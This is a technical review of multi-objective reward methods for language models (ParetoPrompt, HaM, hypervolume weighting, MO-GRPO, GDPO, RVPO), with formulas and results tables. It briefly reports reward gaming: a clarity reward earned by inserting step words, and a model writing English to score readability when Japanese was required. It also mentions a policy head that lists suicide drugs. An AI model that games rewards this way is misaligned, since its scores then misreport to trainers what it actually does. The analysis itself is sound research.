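Zhao and colleagues warn that ParetoPrompt may become inefficient with many objectives, because one prompt will rarely dominate another. With four unrelated objectives and no ties, this happens in only one pair in eight. Yet in a preliminary test with four objectives, ParetoPrompt reached a hypervolume of 30,861, compared with 6,279 for using the sum of the objectives as the reward and 16,895 for ranking pairs by that sum. The test did not include the hypervolume reward.

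Another experiment trained the classification policies with perplexity as the measure of fluency, then tested them with the usual grammar score. Perplexity is higher when GPT-2 assigns lower probabilities to the words in the prompt. Compared with training on the grammar score, hypervolume fell by an average of 15.7 points for the sum, 16.9 for the hypervolume reward and 7.4 for ParetoPrompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this robustness to dominance, which stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores. But the two measures don't produce the same order. Their rank correlation is only −0.47, and because low perplexity is good, −1 would mean that they always agree. Pairs ranked by sum, which does depend on scale, lost only 5.3 points, though from lower starting scores. So the pairwise loss may explain more of the robustness than dominance does.

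ParetoPrompt's user has to sample prompts, score them and pick one, because they cannot ask for a particular trade-off. In the rewriting task, the policy writes 64 prompts for each review. Scoring each prompt on 128 outputs, as in the experiments, requires 8,192 outputs per review.

### HaM: several policies trained as a set

HaM, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, trains several policies at once so that together they cover a large hypervolume. It uses neither a frozen model nor reinforcement learning. The policies learn from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, which reward models have rated from 0 to 1 on each objective. Policy $k$ gets the following score on objective $j$:

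$$v_{k,j} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{1}{z}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_j(x,y) \log p_k(y \mid x) \,\big]\right).$$

Here $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to a response in the dataset, and $z$ is a constant that brings the scores between 0 and 1. The score is high if the policy gives high probability to responses with high rewards. Training maximises the hypervolume of all the policies' score vectors, measured from the origin. These vectors differ from the average rewards of the policies' own outputs, which the experiments use to test the result.

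An example with two policies shows how the shared objective makes them specialise. If their scores are (0.7, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7), the covered area is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.45.$$

A small increase in the first policy's first score adds 0.5 times that increase to the area. The same increase in its second score adds only 0.2 times as much, because the other policy already covers most of that space. The gradient therefore favours the score on which each policy already leads. If each policy instead maximised the product of its own two scores, these figures would be 0.5 and 0.7, and training would push harder on the weaker score.

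Under the same formula, a policy that is worse than another on every objective has zero gradient of its own, because its rectangle lies inside the other's. It can then recover only through changes to shared parameters or random variation between batches.

Storing five complete language models would take a lot of memory, so the policies share one transformer and differ only in their output heads. Mukherjee and colleagues train all the heads and add LoRA to the shared part. Five heads for OPT-6.7B, the larger of their two models, have about a billion weights in total (about 206 million each), which is more than a small steering component.

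The baselines are a weighted sum and Rewards in Context (RiC). For the weighted sum, Mukherjee and colleagues trained five separate models on the same scores, with weights on the first of two objectives of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. RiC is a single model that reads the desired reward levels in its prompt. There were four tasks:

- harmlessness and helpfulness;
- harmlessness and humour;
- faithful summaries without hallucination;
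- harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together.

Each task had three training set-ups: OPT-350M, OPT-6.7B, and OPT-350M with extra rounds of training on generated responses.

HaM's front dominated the weighted-sum front in 8 of these 12 comparisons, and it also dominated RiC's front in 8. One front dominates another if, for each point on the other front, it has some point that dominates it. HaM did best on harmlessness and humour, where it dominated both baselines in all three set-ups. On summaries, it dominated the weighted sum in only one of three. The front improved slightly with more policies, and eight policies clearly did better than four.

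Mukherjee and colleagues divided 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each policy on each cluster. A point can therefore lie on the front because its cluster contains easy prompts. All methods faced the same clusters, so the comparison is fair, but the front doesn't show what a user would get on average from one policy.

The advantage over weighted sums is also unlikely to come from dents in the front. Because the scores contain a logarithm, their front has no dents if the network can represent any probability distribution. Weighted sums could then reach every trade-off that HaM can, but the user would have to find suitable weights, whereas HaM spaces the policies automatically.

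Learning from a fixed dataset limits how far a policy can specialise. Suppose a prompt has two equally common responses, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The policy that maximises that objective gives the better response a probability of only 75%, because it imitates responses in proportion to their rewards. Reinforcement learning on the same rewards could raise that probability to almost 100%.

A set of policies that covers the front well can also include some that nobody should deploy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which drugs would be suitable for suicide. One head lists some and another says it cannot give medical advice, so someone still has to decide which heads to offer users.

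### Hypervolume as a multiplier on a weighted sum

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (September 2025) used hypervolume to rate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They trained Qwen3-8B itself to solve mathematics problems, again without a separate steering policy. The objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each with a reward of 0 or 1 per answer. The clarity rule checks for explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second", so a model could learn to insert these words without explaining anything better.

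The user first chooses fixed weights for the objectives. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to each problem in a batch.
2. The program computes the weighted sum of every answer's rewards.
3. It multiplies all the sums by the same number $m$ and updates the model.
4. It tests the new checkpoint on validation problems and computes $\Delta\text{HV}$, the hypervolume that this checkpoint adds to the best ones so far.
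5. It sets the multiplier for the next step to

$$m = 0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta\text{HV}).$$

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large inputs, so a checkpoint that adds nothing halves the next step's rewards, and one that adds 0.03 multiplies them by about 0.55. If all scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the origin, a checkpoint would have to add 0.35 to restore a multiplier of 1, which would rarely happen after the early steps.

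The multiplier doesn't affect which answer in a step scores highest. With equal weights, A and B score 0.6 and C scores 0.55. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.3 and 0.275, so A and B still score highest. The reward remains a weighted sum, and hypervolume affects only how strongly each step trains the model. Lu and colleagues motivate their work by noting that fixed weighted sums miss dents in a Pareto front, but their multiplier doesn't solve this problem.

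With GRPO's standard formula, the multiplier should have almost no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm) and RLOO don't divide by it, so the multiplier works much like a learning rate, with larger steps after a checkpoint that has expanded the front.

### Weights that follow the gradients

Lu and colleagues' second method needs no weights from the user. It starts with equal weights, computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective at every step and changes the weights according to

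$$I_i = g_i^\top \sum_k g_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\eta I_i/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\eta I_k/\mu)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ controls how quickly the weights change. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others.

For the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1) from the section on MORL-Prompt, the values of $I$ are 9 and 1. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, equal weights become 0.69 and 0.31 after one step. MGDA instead gives the larger gradient a weight of 0.1 and the smaller one 0.9. Lu and colleagues want to concentrate on objectives that still have room to improve, whereas MGDA is designed to find a step that improves all of them equally.

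This rule can also neglect an objective that conflicts with the rest. If the second gradient is (−1, 1), a step with equal weights already makes the second objective worse. The values of $I$ are then 6 and −1, and the rule cuts the second objective's weight from 0.5 to 0.33. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues say this happened because the model learned to be concise quickly and needed less further training on it.

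At any one step, the reward is still a weighted sum. Changing the weights during training can take the model through trade-offs that it could not have converged to under any fixed weights, and saving checkpoints can preserve them. But a front made of checkpoints shows only the trade-offs that one model passed through. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on several rewards, notes that the hypervolume of a single final checkpoint measures the size of the improvement, not the diversity of a set of solutions.

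### Accuracy, length and clarity in mathematics

The next table shows results on the MATH-500 problems, averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints of each run. Accuracy is in percent and length is in tokens. In the first three rows, accuracy has half the weight and each of the other objectives has a quarter. The gradient-based runs used a learning rate that fell during training, so Lu and colleagues trained new fixed-weight baselines to compare them with.

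| Method | GRPO: accuracy | Length | Clarity | REINFORCE: accuracy | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, constant rate | 83.2 | 701 | 0.962 | 78.9 | 837 | 0.977 |
| Hypervolume-guided, constant rate | 85.0 | 619 | 0.970 | 80.5 | 827 | 0.988 |
| Fixed weights, falling rate | 83.6 | 831 | 0.948 | 76.4 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| Gradient-based, falling rate | 83.6 | 650 | 0.980 | 80.2 | 1,202 | 0.868 |

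Hypervolume guidance improved all three measures in both of these comparisons. Across three algorithms and three weight settings, it did so in four of nine cases, with mixed results in the other five. But if the GRPO runs used the standard formula, the multiplier cancelled out, and the 1.8-point gain in accuracy is mostly variation between runs. The gain with REINFORCE is no larger, at 1.6 points, and for that algorithm Lu and colleagues trained each version three times and reported the run that converged fastest.

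The gradient-based method has a larger lead over its own baselines. With GRPO, it matched the best accuracy of three fixed-weight runs and used at least 180 fewer tokens. However, the falling learning rate had made those baselines worse. With a constant rate and more weight on conciseness and clarity, fixed weights reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as the gradient-based result. With REINFORCE, the constant-rate baseline in the table wrote much shorter and clearer answers than the gradient-based model, at slightly lower accuracy.

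Lu and colleagues later compared all methods at the same constant learning rate, on further datasets and on models from the DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. The gradient-based method had the best trade-offs overall in their plots, and this is better evidence for it than the main table.

Lu and colleagues also implemented PAMA, He and Maghsudi's method, themselves as a baseline. It reached only 34 to 38% accuracy, with answers close to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

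The gradient-based method reached its front in 6.1 fewer steps than its baselines on average, or about 9% fewer. But computing a separate gradient for each objective takes time, even with only the middle layers included. A full run took about 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 for hypervolume guidance, which saved no steps on average.

The three objectives conflict little on Qwen3-8B, since training made answers shorter without making them less accurate. On Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report that their methods gave limited gains. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how quickly a model can improve on several compatible objectives than of how it should trade off conflicting ones.

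### Choosing among existing prompts

Someone who already has a list of prompts can find the best trade-offs among them without training a policy. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (ICLR 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a player has to learn which slot machines pay best from a limited number of pulls. Here each prompt is a machine, and each pull tests the prompt on one randomly chosen input.

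The search divides its budget into rounds. In each round, it tests the prompts it has not yet classified, updates their estimated reward vectors and computes a Pareto gap for each prompt. A large gap means that the prompt is clearly on or off the Pareto front, so the search can classify it and use the remaining tests on closer cases.

For a dominated prompt, the gap is the largest margin by which some prompt on the front beats it on every objective. D = (0, 0.3) has a gap of 0.3, because B beats it by 0.3 on one score and 0.6 on the other. This is the additive epsilon indicator with its sign reversed, since B could lose 0.3 on both scores and still match D. For a prompt on the front, the gap measures the smallest change that would make its classification wrong. C has a gap of 0.25, because A would dominate it if C's harmlessness were just over 0.25 lower.

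The experiments used 100 news-summarisation prompts written by Llama 3. The two objectives were brevity and overlap with a reference summary. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, both frozen, wrote the summaries. One version of the search averages each prompt's scores. Another trains a network with 30 hidden units to predict scores from a numerical representation of the prompt, so testing one prompt also helps predict the scores of similar ones. This network doesn't write or change any prompts.

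With eight to ten tests per prompt, both versions recovered about 90% of the hypervolume of the true front, while testing every prompt the same number of times recovered 80 to 85%. With Llama 3 on the CNN/DailyMail articles, the hypervolumes after ten tests per prompt were 0.175 for simple averaging, 0.172 with the predictor and 0.163 for equal testing. After three tests per prompt, simple averaging was no better than equal testing, at 0.150 against 0.152, while the predictor reached 0.163.

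The benefit was much larger when the user could set a limit in advance, such as a minimum brevity score, and wanted the best prompt that met it. In the same setting with ten tests per prompt, the bandit methods chose prompts with an average overlap score of 0.160, compared with 0.018 for equal testing. A prompt counted as zero if its brevity score was more than 10% below the limit, and equal testing usually picked such a prompt. The bandit methods sometimes failed too, averaging only 0.032 and 0.072 with Gemma on the same articles and 100 prompts.

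Testing each of 100 prompts ten times requires 1,000 outputs, whereas training ParetoPrompt to rewrite reviews took about 10 million. The bandit search can use so few outputs because it tests only the prompts on its list, so the best trade-off it can find depends on the person or model that wrote them.

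## MO-GRPO, GDPO and RVPO: repairing the single combined reward

Learning a whole set of trade-offs takes extra policies or samples, and someone still has to choose among the results. A designer who wants one good compromise may only need to repair the weighted sum. Many failures blamed on the weighted sum come from how the rewards are scaled. One reward may vary far more than the others, or the algorithm may standardise the total (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation) when it should have standardised each reward first.

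The example of objective collapse in the section on MORL-Prompt supports this view. Averaging the style and content scores made content worse, mainly because style had twice the standard deviation. If we divide each score by its own standard deviation before adding, the covariances with the total $S$ become

$$\text{Cov}(\text{content}, S) = \frac{0.01}{0.1} - \frac{0.015}{0.2} = 0.025, \qquad \text{Cov}(\text{style}, S) = \frac{0.04}{0.2} - \frac{0.015}{0.1} = 0.05.$$

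Both are positive, so a small training step now raises both rewards. This works for any two rewards that aren't exact opposites. With three rewards it can fail. If one reward has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its total is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so training lowers it.

If the scores already share a scale, a plain average may be enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 models on the average of four scores between 0 and 1 in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. On the smallest model, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and politeness, meaningfulness and actionability rose by 0.04 to 0.13. The same scoring model produced both the rewards and the test results, so the results show that no score collapsed but don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

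### MO-GRPO: the reward that varies most decides the advantage

GRPO normally adds up each output's rewards and standardises the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the resulting advantage follows each reward. For a large group and $K$ uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_K$, the correlation is

$$\text{Corr}(v_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_K^2}}.$$

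If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$ and $5/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.98$. The policy learns almost entirely from the second reward, even if its larger spread is only noise. Dividing by the total's standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks both contributions by the same factor.

MO-GRPO standardises first and adds afterwards:

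$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{v^{(i)}_k - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k},$$

where the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ come from the group. Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 50 options and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

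Within a group, MO-GRPO still computes a weighted sum, with each reward's weight equal to one over its standard deviation. Suppose a group has three outputs, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness: A = (0.9, 0.3), B = (0.3, 0.9) and C = (0.55, 0.55). Both scores have the same spread, so A and B tie and C comes last. No other weighted sum would rank C first either. Doubling all the harmlessness scores no longer changes the ranking, but adding another output can. If the policy also samples D = (0, 0.3), the spread of helpfulness grows, so helpfulness gets less weight, and B scores 1.16 to A's 0.53.

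Standardising each reward also magnifies trivial differences on any one objective, as GRPO does with a single reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that when the rewards for a prompt have lower variance, dividing by their standard deviation gives a noisier gradient estimate.

The IB-GRPO paper by Wang and colleagues incorrectly describes MO-GRPO as using hypervolume contribution as its reward. The formula above has no reference point or volume, and Ichihara and colleagues never mention hypervolume.

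### Readable text in the wrong language

The main experiment trained LoRA adapters for three models with about 3 billion weights each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measures closeness to a reference translation, and the other measures readability. GPT-4o mini compared their translations with those of the untrained models.

| Model and method | BLEURT | Readability | Wins against untrained model |
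|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO gave up accuracy for readability on all three models. The GRPO-trained Llama sometimes wrote simple English instead of Japanese, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO avoided this, but the win rates are hard to interpret. The MO-GRPO version of Qwen scores almost the same as the untrained model on both rewards, yet wins 88.8% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini. Training must have changed something else, either a quality that neither reward measures or a feature that the judge tends to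 favor.

When translating into Chinese, the GRPO-trained Llama produced non-Chinese outputs 68.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then changed the readability reward to penalize output in the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from the rewards' unequal spread combined with a readability score that a model could earn in the wrong language, and fixing either one was enough to prevent it.

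Another test supports the diagnosis more directly. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept those values fixed throughout training. The collapse disappeared here too, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. This suggests that each reward needs a sensible scale, which the designer can set in advance. Fixed values also stop an output like D from changing the weights, although they may suit some kinds of text better than others.

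MO-GRPO barely changed the model's scores when the rewards conflicted strongly. In a test of general instruction-following, one reward came from a reward model that tended to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers of the reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider it best to stay close to the original model in such a case, but a method that learned nothing would also have stayed close. MO-GRPO may have changed the scores so little because opposing rewards nearly cancel once they are standardised, which leaves small advantages.

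### GDPO: totals of 0 and 1 look like totals of 0 and 2

Four months later, in January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same formula in *GDPO*, starting from a different problem. Suppose the policy writes two outputs per question, and each output receives two rewards, each either 0 or 1. On one question, the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. On another, the first output earns neither and the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2.

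The totals 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The totals 0 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. GRPO therefore gives both pairs the same advantages, −1 and 1, and earning two rewards counts no more than earning one. GDPO standardises each reward separately. On the second question, the better output gets 1 for each reward, so the summed advantages are −2 and 2. (Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which turns 1 and 2 into 0.71 and 1.41.)

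GDPO then standardises the sums again, this time over the whole batch of questions:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{v^{(i)}_k - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}.$$

The batch step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards and keeps the second question's advantages twice as large as the first's. Without it, some training runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, also reports that the step matters for stability. Liu and colleagues do not cite MO-GRPO, but the formula is the same as MO-GRPO's apart from this step and the weights $w_k$.

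Standardising each reward separately preserves fewer differences between outputs than Liu and colleagues suggest. In their example, three outputs have equal totals, but the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, not the non-zero advantages the paper reports, because the standardised scores are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which add up to zero. With three rewards, GDPO can separate outputs with equal totals. If two outputs earn only the first reward, a third earns only the second and a fourth earns only the third, the advantages before the batch step are −0.15 for the first two and 0.15 for the others, which earned rarer rewards.

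*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish outputs whose rewards have the same weighted sum, whereas standardising each reward separately generally can. But separate standardising does this by changing the weights, so a designer who chose the original weights carefully may not want those outputs to be distinguished.

### Tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained whole models, not small steering policies. For tool use, they combined a reward of 0 or 1 for format with a reward from −3 to 3 for the tool calls. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On a 3-billion-weight model, GDPO led by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting.

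They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which does distinguish a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 from one with totals of 0 and 2. Its accuracy was 29.3%, and none of its answers had the correct format. The rewards' unequal ranges may explain this. When only the format differs within a group, ordinary GRPO scales up the difference, whereas the version without division leaves it small compared with differences in correctness in other groups. GDPO's gains on this task may therefore come more from equalising the rewards' scales than from distinguishing between totals. Running GRPO with both rewards on the same range would help separate the two effects.

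In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens, and each was either 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on the AIME competition and, after the slash, the share of answers that were too long, both in percent.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
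| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length rewarded only if correct | 55.4 / 85.6 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten. But in the first three rows, all the trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training, because learning to keep answers short, the easier objective, had made them worse at answering correctly.

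Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the number of overlong answers, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues had more success with a different reward, which credits a short answer only if it is also correct (the last row). If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $s$ is 1 for a short one, the total reward becomes $c + w\,cs$. The product $cs$ makes this a nonlinear scalarisation. A wrong answer gets no credit for being short, and GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose above the untrained model's.

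On four programming benchmarks, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's when the rewards were for passing tests and staying short. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed.

### RVPO: from the average towards the worst objective

With GDPO, an output can still make up for a bad score on one objective with a good score on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, keep the separate standardising and replace the sum. If an output's standardised scores on $M$ objectives are $Z_1, \ldots, Z_M$, its advantage before a final batch step is

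$$A = -\frac{1}{k} \ln\left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k Z_j} \right).$$

This kind of expression is called LogSumExp. The lower a score, the larger its exponential, so low scores count for more. The setting $k$ controls how much more. To see what happens when $k$ is small, write each score as $Z_j = \mu + \delta_j$, where $\mu$ is the output's average score. Taking $\mu$ out of the logarithm gives

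$$A = \mu - \frac{1}{k} \ln\left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_j e^{-k\delta_j} \right).$$

For small $k$, each exponential is roughly $1 - k\delta_j + k^2\delta_j^2/2$. The deviations $\delta_j$ average zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of their squares is the variance $s^2$ of the output's scores. Since $\ln(1+x) \approx x$ for small $x$,

$$A \approx \mu - \frac{k}{2}\, s^2.$$

The advantage $A$ is the average of the standardised scores minus a penalty for unevenness. When $k$ is very large, the biggest exponential outweighs the others, and $A$ approaches the lowest score. Standardised scores of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5 for every $k$. Scores of (1, 0) have the same average, but they give 0.38 at $k = 1$ and 0.28 at $k = 2$, and approach 0 as $k$ grows.

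RVPO is a nonlinear scalarisation and can rank the balanced output first when weighted sums do not. In the group A, B and C, C scores −0.14 at $k = 1$, while A and B each score −0.54. C ranks first for any $k$ above about 0.28.

However, a low standardised score means that an output did worse than the rest of its group, not that the policy is doing badly on that objective overall. A criterion that none of 16 answers meets has no effect on their ranking. Suppose 15 of the 16 meet an easy criterion and only one meets a hard one. At $k = 1$, an answer that meets both has an advantage 0.96 higher than a typical answer, which meets only the easy one, while an answer that fails both has an advantage 3.17 lower. With a plain average, both differences would be 2.07. RVPO therefore trains a policy more strongly to avoid unusual failures than to repeat unusual successes.

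### HealthBench with up to 17 criteria

Montero and colleagues trained whole Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical questions. Each question had its own list of 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o mini judged whether an answer met each one. During training, $k$ rose from 0.5 to 2. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with its own scoring criteria. The table gives averages over five random seeds for each run's best and last checkpoints.

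| Method | 3B best | 3B last | 7B best | 7B last | 14B best | 14B last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall grade | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

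The paper's abstract compares RVPO's 0.254 with GDPO's 0.207 on the largest model. RVPO leads the strongest alternative by only 0.011, less than its standard deviation between seeds (0.017). On the smaller models, RVPO's best checkpoints score the same or nearly the same as those of the plain weighted sum.

The last checkpoints differ much more because many runs collapsed. GDPO averaged 0.042 on the 14-billion-weight model with a standard deviation of 0.084, as it would if four runs fell to zero and the fifth scored 0.21. RVPO's runs collapsed less, which matters most to someone who can't test checkpoints during training and keep the best one.

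GDPO did worse than the ordinary weighted sum at the best checkpoints of the two larger models, perhaps partly because it had lost the criteria's weights. The training data give essential criteria more weight than optional ones, for example 1.0 rather than 0.3. Montero and colleagues applied these weights before standardising, which cancels them. In a single run on the 7-billion-parameter model, applying them after standardising raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 of a single RVPO run. RVPO did worse with the weights applied after standardising.

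RVPO is also sensitive to $k$. In single runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0. Montero and colleagues chose the setting from these HealthBench results and kept it for the other two model sizes.

Focusing on the lowest score could also give too much influence to an unreliable judge. When Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the judgements on one criterion, that criterion's weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the lowest-score rule, but only to 1.2 times under RVPO. Neither method's HealthBench score changed noticeably. On tool use with two rewards, RVPO learned the format faster than GDPO, but the two methods reached about the same final accuracy.

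### Weights, priorities and missing comparisons

Standardising each reward separately removes accidental differences in scale, but someone still has to decide how much each objective matters. MO-GRPO weights every reward equally, which Ichihara and colleagues warn is unsuitable when, for example, safety matters more than style. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that correlated rewards reinforce one another in GDPO's sum. If two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both, the first two each have a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, while the third has a correlation of only 0.46. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) adds that a reward contributes little to the batch if it differs between outputs in only a few groups.

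The right weights may also change during training. In tool-use training with GRPO, *SAW* (2026) found that the relative spread of the correctness reward soon fell almost to zero, while the format reward's relative spread stayed much higher. SAW therefore adjusts the weights as training proceeds. *SMOPD* (2026) objects that all such methods fix one trade-off in a single model. It instead trains a separate teacher for each reward, then merges them.

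A language model that grades outputs and also chooses the weights can change those weights when only the wording changes. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes. Rewording a plan without changing its content made the judge weigh the travellers differently. For groups of eight, this alone moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average. They avoid this by setting the weights from the request before the judge sees any plan.

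A designer who wants one reward to take strict priority over another can use a rule instead of a weight, such as Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the standardised scores so that an output the main reward disfavours can't score higher than one it favours, whatever their secondary rewards.

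MO-GRPO and GDPO cannot reach trade-offs like C with any choice of weights. RVPO is one nonlinear alternative, and *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes another from recommender systems. It rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 within the group, raises very low scores to a small minimum and takes a geometric mean. With equal weights and a minimum of 0.01, C would get 0.42 and the other two 0.10. *OneTrans-GSR* notes that this method does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal result.

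Of the three repairs, only GDPO appears to have been compared directly with an indicator or a dominance-based method, and other researchers ran those tests. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both report that their own methods did better than GDPO. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) also compares a dominance-based method with GDPO, on programming problems where each test case is a separate reward. Montero and colleagues leave such comparisons for RVPO to future work.

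None of the three papers tests its formula on a small steering policy. The closest case is *APE* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generation and editing. Jafari and colleagues compared several training signals on a small prompt-writing network, but their study predates these repairs and did not include a version that standardises each reward before adding them. It therefore can't show whether the product would still beat the average in the Shakespeare task if the average used standardised rewards.
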